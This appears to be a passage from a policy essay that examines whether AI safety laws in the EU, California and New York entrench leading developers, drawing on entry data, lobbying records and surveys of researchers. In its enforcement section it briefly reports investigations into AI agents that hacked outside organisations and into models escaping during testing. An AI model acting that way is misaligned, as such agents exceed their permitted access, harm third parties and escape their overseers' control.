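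The timing of GPT-5's release, however, suggests that OpenAI placed little value on an extra year before enforcement. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI become enforceable in 2026 for new models but in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). OpenAI could have gained the extra year by releasing GPT-5 before 2 August 2025, but it released the model on 7 August. A small company might have valued the extra year more.

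This silence is only modest evidence, because companies rarely announce a decision not to train a model, and a start-up looking for investors has good reason not to say that a law deterred it.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies not already in informal contact with the office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission has not named the providers.

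Critics could fairly object to that pattern, because a company that talks to the regulator regularly can find out what the regulator wants before a formal letter arrives, while an outsider has to work it out from the letter and can be fined for an incomplete answer. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have already drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. His firm acts as a representative for providers, so it has an interest in their taking the duty seriously. Even so, a small developer outside Europe does have to pay for a representative.

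The publicly known investigations concern leading developers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. According to press reports summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the Act generally exempts tests before release, and the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. In late November the Commission was still asking both companies for details, while The Future Society and other groups urged it to move on to evaluations and fines, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

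No lawsuit seeking a penalty under California's SB 53 is publicly known. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. From January 2027, the state must publish yearly totals of safety incidents. ZwillGen notes that these will be anonymised, so they may not show whether small or large companies are reporting.

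Some small companies had written safety frameworks before any law required one. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025, including Magic, a small coding start-up, as well as Cohere, Google and Microsoft. A start-up can evidently write a framework, at least when it decides how detailed to make it.

The record so far is limited evidence because enforcement has been light, and a law that isn't strictly enforced burdens companies less than its text suggests. But the fall in European venture deals after the GDPR came in the law's first year, before most of the large fines. If investors feared the AI laws as much as they seem to have feared the GDPR, some sign of that should probably have appeared by now.

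### New developers and new models

No public body counts entrants. The table lists some of the better-known developers other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that have raised money or released a model since August 2025.

| Developer | Type of company | Funding or release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence | Founded after the EU duties began | Raised about $1bn, March 2026 |
| Reflection AI | Start-up founded in 2024 | Raised $2bn, October 2025 |
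| Arcee AI | Start-up founded in 2023 | Trinity Large, open weights, January 2026 |
| Mistral AI | Start-up founded in 2023 | Large 4, open weights, October 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up founded in 2023 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 |
| Meituan | Chinese delivery company | LongCat-Flash, open weights, September 2025 |
| Xiaomi | Chinese phone maker | MiMo-V2-Flash, open weights, December 2025 |
| Amazon | American retailer and cloud provider | Ergo, open weights, December 2026 |

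The last three are not the small developers that critics worry about. Amazon had been releasing its own models since 2023, so Ergo is a new product from an existing competitor. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Mistral has to comply with the EU Act in its home market, but it too was in business before the duties began.

Only Advanced Machine Intelligence was founded afterwards. Its founder, Yann LeCun, in 2023 accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. He based the company in Paris, under the strictest of the laws now in force, and still raised about $1 billion. However, LeCun is too famous to be a typical founder, and raising money is weaker evidence of entry than releasing a competitive model. Investors were also funding new labs on this scale before the duties applied. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab each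 raised about $2 billion in 2025.

Arcee AI, an American company with about 30 employees, is closer to the small developer in the critics' argument. Its Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them for each token, and Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens. By the usual formula that took

6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about an eighth of the EU's threshold for the full duties and just over 1 per cent of the American one. Arcee put its total spending at $20 million, which also paid for smaller models in the same family. If the company had faced the whole €820,000 that The Future Society estimated for a model of about this size, compliance would have added less than 5 per cent. That is well below the 20 per cent calculated earlier for a lean firm, because Arcee spent several times as much as that imaginary company.

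A full count would also subtract developers that lost their independence. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha. Neither deal is known to be related to safety laws.

### Where the money went

Venture funding has become concentrated in a few companies. Crunchbase, which tracks investment in start-ups, counted about $300 billion worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, roughly two and a half times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion of it, or 57 per cent. Other companies raised some $128 billion, which is still about as much as all start-ups raised in the first quarter of 2025.

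Neither the 57 per cent nor the $128 billion is strong evidence about the effect of regulation, though critics can cite the first and defenders the second. Investors would favour a few companies with or without safety laws if they thought only those companies could afford enough chips. Blaming safety rules would require evidence that concentration increased when the rules took effect, and by more than the price of chips can explain.

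### What continued entry can rule out

A comparison group of developers unaffected by the laws is hard to find. The EU Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and few serious developers would give up customers in California. Chinese developers are a poor comparison because American chip controls have constrained them over the same period.

The funding boom is a further problem. Let g be the growth in the number of entrants that would have occurred without the laws, and e the share of entrants that the laws deter. The number of entrants then changes by a factor of

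(1 + g) × (1 − e)

If the boom would have doubled entry and the laws deterred one entrant in five, entry would still rise by 60 per cent (2 × 0.8 = 1.6), and observers might conclude that the laws did no harm. Entry would fall only if the share of entrants deterred, e, were greater than g / (1 + g), where g is the proportional growth in entry that the boom would have caused without the laws. Here g is 1, so the threshold is one half. Rising entry during such a boom therefore shows that the laws deterred fewer than half of potential entrants, but the effect could still be serious.

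There are also too few new developers near the frontier for statistics to help much. Suppose that an average of four a year would cross a compute threshold, independently of one another. Chance alone would produce three or fewer in about 43 per cent of years, so a drop from four to three would be almost no evidence of a real decline.

Most of the start-ups that did enter were exempt from the heaviest duties. Arcee's release is good evidence that a small company can still build a large model under the current laws, and it counts against the fear that the laws would do great indirect harm, for example by scaring investors or cutting off the supply of open weights. It does not show how a start-up would cope with the full duties, because Arcee was not subject to them. Continued entry is even weaker evidence about the effects of the MONITOR Act or similar proposals, since no developer on the list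 had to wait for official approval under the laws studied here.

### Data that would measure the effect

The most useful evidence would be the exact amount of computation used to train each model. If developers were holding back to avoid a law, there would be more models than expected just below its threshold and fewer just above. Researchers would fit a smooth curve to the number of models further from the threshold, use it to predict how many should fall just below, and subtract that prediction from the actual number. If the curve predicted six models between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and there were 15, the excess would be nine. They would also need to repeat the calculation for years before the law, since some of the nine might be below the threshold because they were trained efficiently, not because their developers were avoiding the law.

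Outsiders can't currently identify models trained just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold with much confidence, because many developers keep their computation secret and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two could put a model on the wrong side. Developers have to notify the Commission only when they cross the threshold, so the notifications don't cover the models a researcher would need. The Commission could request the figures for many of those models, since the basic documentation includes training computation, although free open-source models are mostly exempt. According to Uuk, the groups that wrote to EU leaders in November complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check computation independently.

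Revenue would be a weaker test, because few fast-growing developers would stay just below $500 million for long. Researchers could instead look for companies that split off their AI business or postponed a large training run as they approached that figure.

Release dates are easier to collect. For each model, one could count the days between its American and European releases, then see whether the gap grew after August 2025 and whether it grew more for small developers. Models below 10^25 FLOP would serve as a rough comparison group, because their developers have only the basic duties. This method would detect delays specific to Europe, but not cases where a law made a developer postpone its release everywhere.

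None of these measures would count founders who decided not to enter the market after reading a bill. Researchers might identify them by surveying investors about which proposals they turned down and why, ideally before mentioning regulation. Even then, investors who dislike regulation may be more likely to recall the law than a weak business plan as their reason for rejecting a proposal.

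## What companies have lobbied for, and what it says about motive

The leading AI companies have mostly campaigned against strict safety laws and in favor of exempting small developers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they wanted the laws to shut out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which was stricter than any of the American laws that followed it, and their trade groups have fought milder bills since. Anthropic is the main exception, though it has been more willing to support mild laws than strict ones.

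### The record, bill by bill

The critics' best evidence dates from 2023, before there was an American bill to support or oppose. Nine days after Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, Microsoft proposed it too, for highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so its endorsement was hardly independent. Google disagreed with both companies and told the Commerce Department that existing agencies should each regulate AI in their own field.

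In Europe, where legislators were already working on a law, OpenAI wanted less regulation. It told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3, its general-purpose model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft also argued that the main duties should fall on companies that put AI to risky uses, rather than on those that supply the models. Many of the companies that use AI in these ways are small, so this lobbying could have hurt small firms by weakening the rules for large ones.

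Some new companies also lobbied for weaker rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Kevin Wei and colleagues, describes how Cédric O, a former French official, helped found the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the AI Act.

SB 1047 is a better test of motive because it offered the leading companies a real barrier to smaller competitors. The bill could have kept a dangerous model off the market and exposed its developer to large penalties. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener to oppose it, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with such risks. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that within 15 months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying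 against what it calls "a minor safety provision." That phrase understates the bill's powers, which make OpenAI's opposition harder to reconcile with a wish for barriers.

OpenAI may still have wanted a different barrier, such as a federal licence that it had helped to design. SB 1047's penalties would have been a particular worry for the company with the most widely used models. But in May 2025, when senators asked Altman about requiring government approval before release, he said it would be "disastrous", although he had proposed a similar policy two years earlier.

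Google and Meta also wrote letters against SB 1047. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to penalise developers mainly after their models had caused harm, rather than enforce precautions beforehand, and it opposed creating a new agency. Legislators made many of these changes. Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but "we are not certain of this". The AI Now Institute fairly calls this waffling, but the changes Anthropic asked for would have reduced the bill's burden on every developer it covered, including newcomers.

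Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI was little more than a year old and trying to catch up with OpenAI, which opposed it. But Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time, and he could afford compliance more easily than most founders.

In 2025, Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pushed for the ban, as did the venture capital firm a16z. A company that relied on state laws to hold off its rivals would not ask Congress to suspend those laws. Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

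That September, Anthropic became the first major developer to endorse SB 53. OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it. Anthropic's revenue was already well above the law's $500 million threshold, so it had endorsed a law that would impose costs on it that most start-ups would not have to pay.

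New York's RAISE Act met more resistance. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, two trade groups whose backers include Google, urged Governor Hochul to veto it. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by a16z, did the same. The network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Some of the ads portrayed the act as bad for start-ups.

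Transformer names one start-up, Safe Superintelligence, that the bill's original $100 million spending test would probably have covered. The company had no revenue but was thought to be doing very large training runs, and a16z is an investor in it. The advertisements were therefore wrong about start-ups in general, but a16z had good reason to worry about this one.

Anthropic took no position on the RAISE Act when the legislature passed it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the act's large fines were a risk to smaller companies, and Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's co-sponsor, replied that the bill did not apply to them. A company trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to make that complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended act in December.

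| Proposal | Wanted more regulation | Wanted less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act drafts, 2022–23 | European Digital SME Alliance | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Musk; Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z, Y Combinator |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Anthropic, which opposed the ban | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, a16z |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | Industry trade groups; OpenAI, which sought another way to comply |
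| RAISE Act, 2025 | Some start-ups and investors | NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, American Innovators Network |

How much this record should change anyone's mind depends on what each motive would have led a company to do. Suppose there are two explanations of OpenAI's conduct, equally likely at first. Either it wants rules that exclude rivals, or it simply wants to keep its own costs down. If a company of the first kind would oppose a bill like SB 1047 one time in five, and a company of the second kind four times in five, then OpenAI's opposition reduces the probability that it wants to exclude rivals to

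(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

We can infer much less about motive from support for SB 53. A company might support a law this mild because it feared a catastrophe, wanted good publicity, or hoped to burden a large competitor that had done less testing. If all three motives are about equally likely to lead to an endorsement, the endorsement doesn't help us tell which one the company had.

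### Political spending

In August 2025, opponents of state AI laws set up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates). Its backers include a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Joe Lonsdale. According to Tech Brew, the committee had $100 million that November, when it chose as its first target Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and co-author of the RAISE Act. By the end of the year it had raised $125 million. Meta set up its own committees and had committed about $65 million to them by early 2026.

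On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is less than a ninth of what Leading the Future and Meta had together raised or committed. These figures predate the main 2026 election campaign, so the final totals can only be higher.

Brockman's donation is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that safety laws protect OpenAI. He gave the money personally, but he helps run OpenAI, and he funded a campaign against a man who had written one of those laws. But Leading the Future says it wants a national framework that overrides state laws, so its donors may accept light regulation.

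Lonsdale had therefore backed an outside group himself before he complained that people around Anthropic and OpenAI were doing the same. He could still be right about Anthropic, but he is very unlikely to object to backing outside groups in general.

Paperwork alone can't explain donations this large. $125 million would pay for compliance on more than 80 models, even at The Future Society's highest cost estimate. The donors must expect something more expensive, such as liability, delays or stricter laws later. An investor in young companies could sincerely fear all of these.

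a16z has been open about its aims. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, describe bad government policy as the biggest threat to technology start-ups and accuse incumbents of seeking regulations to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". The firm supports politicians who help start-ups and opposes those who don't, whatever their party. But its investments also include Mistral, xAI and OpenAI, which are not little. And in November 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz issued a joint statement with Microsoft's chief executive and president, arguing that governments should regulate AI only where the benefits outweigh the costs. Microsoft is one of the largest incumbents in the industry. If the rules were a rope ladder, it was not trying to pull it up.

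### What smaller firms have asked for

Some small firms have spoken for themselves in this debate, though large companies and investors often speak for them. In June 2024 Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter against SB 1047 that more than a hundred AI start-ups signed. The letter argued that the law should penalise those who misuse a model rather than those who develop it, that the shutdown rule would harm open-source AI, and that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied that criminal penalties would apply only to developers who knowingly lied to the state, and legislators later removed those penalties.

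The letter is good evidence that many founders disliked the bill, but poor evidence of how many would have had to comply, since hardly any of them were planning a $100 million training run. Y Combinator also chose whom to ask, and a founder has little to gain by refusing an investor's request. Other founders disagreed. Simon Last, a co-founder of Notion, a software company that builds on other developers' models, argued publicly for SB 1047. Bores told Tech Brew that some venture capital firms and New York start-ups supported the RAISE Act. He also said that he had sent drafts to all the major developers and revised the bill several times in response to their comments. According to Transformer, he complained that certain Californian venture capital groups had declined to suggest changes and then spent money to defeat the bill.

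Surveys can reach firms that don't sign letters. In 2022 the German initiative appliedAI and several start-up associations asked 113 European AI start-ups about the draft AI Act. Half expected it to slow innovation in Europe, and 16 per cent were considering giving up AI or moving out of the EU. The figures are worrying, but start-ups that felt strongly about the Act were probably more likely to answer, and a firm can say it is considering a move without committing to one. The questions were also largely about high-risk uses, such as hiring software, so the answers have little bearing on rules for frontier models.

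Amazon's cloud business commissioned a larger survey of European companies, which the consultancy Strand Partners published in 2025. It found that 68 per cent had difficulty understanding their responsibilities under the AI Act. Companies estimated that about 40 per cent of their IT spending went on compliance. That estimate is implausibly high if it refers to AI rules alone, and Amazon has reasons to want a simpler Act. The reported confusion is more plausible, and it would affect a small firm without a lawyer more than a large one.

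In late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy were pressing to leave general-purpose models to voluntary codes, the European Digital SME Alliance asked for binding duties on the biggest providers. The alliance says it represents about 45,000 small technology businesses. Its members build products on those models but cannot inspect them, so a law that regulated only the finished products would make them responsible for faults they could neither see nor fix. The alliance's leaders don't necessarily speak for every member, but their reasoning agrees with the economic model by Laufer and colleagues, in which regulating only the company that builds on a general-purpose model transferred profit to the model's supplier.

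Small firms therefore have different interests in this dispute. A start-up that wants to train its own frontier model has reason to fear duties on large models, while one that rents a model may be better off if its supplier has to test it.

### How companies influence policy

Companies also lobby in private, where their positions can differ from those in their public letters. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others who work on AI policy. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most were in the United States, and four interviews covered Europe and Britain.

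Interviewees identified agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. They mentioned influence over academics in ten, control of information in nine, and the news media and the status of technology executives in seven each. Agenda-setting includes telling officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, and publishing a voluntary safety policy that later becomes the starting point for a law. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the examples given. A company that influences a law this way has no need to oppose it and will find it easy to comply with.

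Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. They mentioned attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds. Both changes would have reduced the burden on smaller developers. A change that helps smaller developers can therefore still count as capture if it leaves the public less safe.

Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert thought companies were not yet trying to, because they still had to make their products profitable. Another said that regulatory barriers to entry did not matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". But a former congressional staff member suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors would have to spend more. This is close to Karpf's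 complaint about Anthropic.

The sample is small and not random. People at think tanks and advocacy groups may notice companies resisting rules more readily than companies asking for them. The interviews also took place before any law on general-purpose models was in force and before the fight over SB 1047. Still, the experts' expectations fit later events fairly well. Wei and colleagues also observe that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. A company can therefore endorse a law while its trade association lobbies against it.

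Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture when the accuser stands to gain from weaker rules, citing Andreessen and LeCun among others. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

On 15 October 2026, a day before Anthropic's draft bill leaked, the blogger Scott Alexander published the most detailed defence of the companies' sincerity. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects three cynical explanations of the companies' warnings: that they advertise how powerful the products are, distract from present harms, or are a bid for regulatory capture. Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots "would be incredibly dumb".

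Alexander relies on a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, for the views of outside experts. He reports that over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the sample size and says the respondents had published at top AI venues. It also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

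The figures are in line with that earlier survey. In 2023 the median respondent put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave it at least a 10 per cent chance, so Alexander's "over half" is at about the top of that range. About 70 per cent wanted safety research to get more priority.

Critics say the surveys encourage alarming answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that people underestimate the method because of misunderstandings, and points out that four versions of the question produced similar answers. That addresses the objection about wording, but researchers have no special skill in predicting human extinction, and a probability of 5 per cent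 may mean little more than "unlikely but possible".

A much larger survey seems at first to contradict Alexander, but it asked a different question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. In answer to another question, 87 per cent said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

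Both results can be true, because a researcher may think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The 3 per cent also understates concern about catastrophe in the wider sense that the laws use. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, and someone afraid of AI-designed weapons might have answered "malicious use". But if existential risk were the field's main worry, far more people should have mentioned it. Alexander's evidence shows that many independent researchers take the danger seriously, while the evidence from O'Donovan and colleagues shows that few put it first.

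Both surveys may also have attracted people with strong opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6 per cent response rate, but this counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 5.3 per cent finished it. They ran it in mid-2024, so it also predates two years of rapid progress.

Newer studies suggest that concern is at least as strong now. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over several rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. The threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower than extinction, since it included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities the most responsibility for reducing the risks.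 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Alexander's other examples are individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, both now campaign about the danger. Alexander counts both as unaffiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google for a decade until he resigned in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control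 very soon.

People who give up money to issue a warning probably mean it. Their sincerity does not prove that the executives who stayed are sincere, but some of those who left know the executives well. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. He said that many executives tone down their fears for the press. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect executives to express more fear in public than in private.

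In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, 1,171 current employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Many of them presumably own shares in the leading companies and so have a financial interest in the outcome. But the signatories include John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a young company that would be hurt by a barrier to frontier development.

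Alexander's strongest evidence is the history of the leaders' own opinions. Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed and when, according to Alexander, he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped competing developers could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI developers working with an international body. His recent call to slow down together is recognisably the same idea, which he held before he had a company to protect.

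Altman's record is similar. In early 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that governments should regulate it. OpenAI did not yet exist, and he was president of Y Combinator, which later organised the start-ups' letter against SB 1047.

### Belief and advantage together

Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that the leaders invented the danger to win protection from competitors, but it does not show that their companies ask for the laws that would best reduce that danger. An executive who sincerely fears a catastrophe still has to choose between liability, audits, licences and limits on computation, and he may be more easily convinced by the arguments for whichever would cost his company least. He can therefore be both bootlegger and Baptist, in Yandle's terms, without lying to anyone.

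Widespread concern among independent researchers may even help a company that wants favourable rules. Legislators would probably ignore a company that was alone in warning of disaster, but they listen when professors give the same warning. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that people with more selfish aims can co-opt a company's genuine support for regulation, sometimes by accident.

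A company may also support a mild law to avoid a strict one. This explanation fits much of the record. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and then spoke well of SB 53. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would exempt companies from state laws. Anthropic asked for a lighter SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, and later drafted a federal bill that would make it hard for officials to block a model. Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban fits less well, because the ban would have spared it the state laws without requiring anything in return.

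Wanting mild rules is self-interested, but it isn't the same as wanting to exclude start-ups. A weak law saves a large company money and leaves its smaller competitors much as they were. It may well leave the public less safe than a stricter one would, which is a good reason to distrust what the companies propose.

The leading developers could use these laws against small developers only if the exemptions were removed, and none of them is known to have asked California or New York to remove them. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested exempting companies below about $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research and equipment. Its 2026 draft, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, is the closest any leading developer has come to asking for a law that could reach much smaller companies. If Anthropic resisted adding a revenue or spending test to that draft, critics would have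 better evidence about its motive than anything on record so far.
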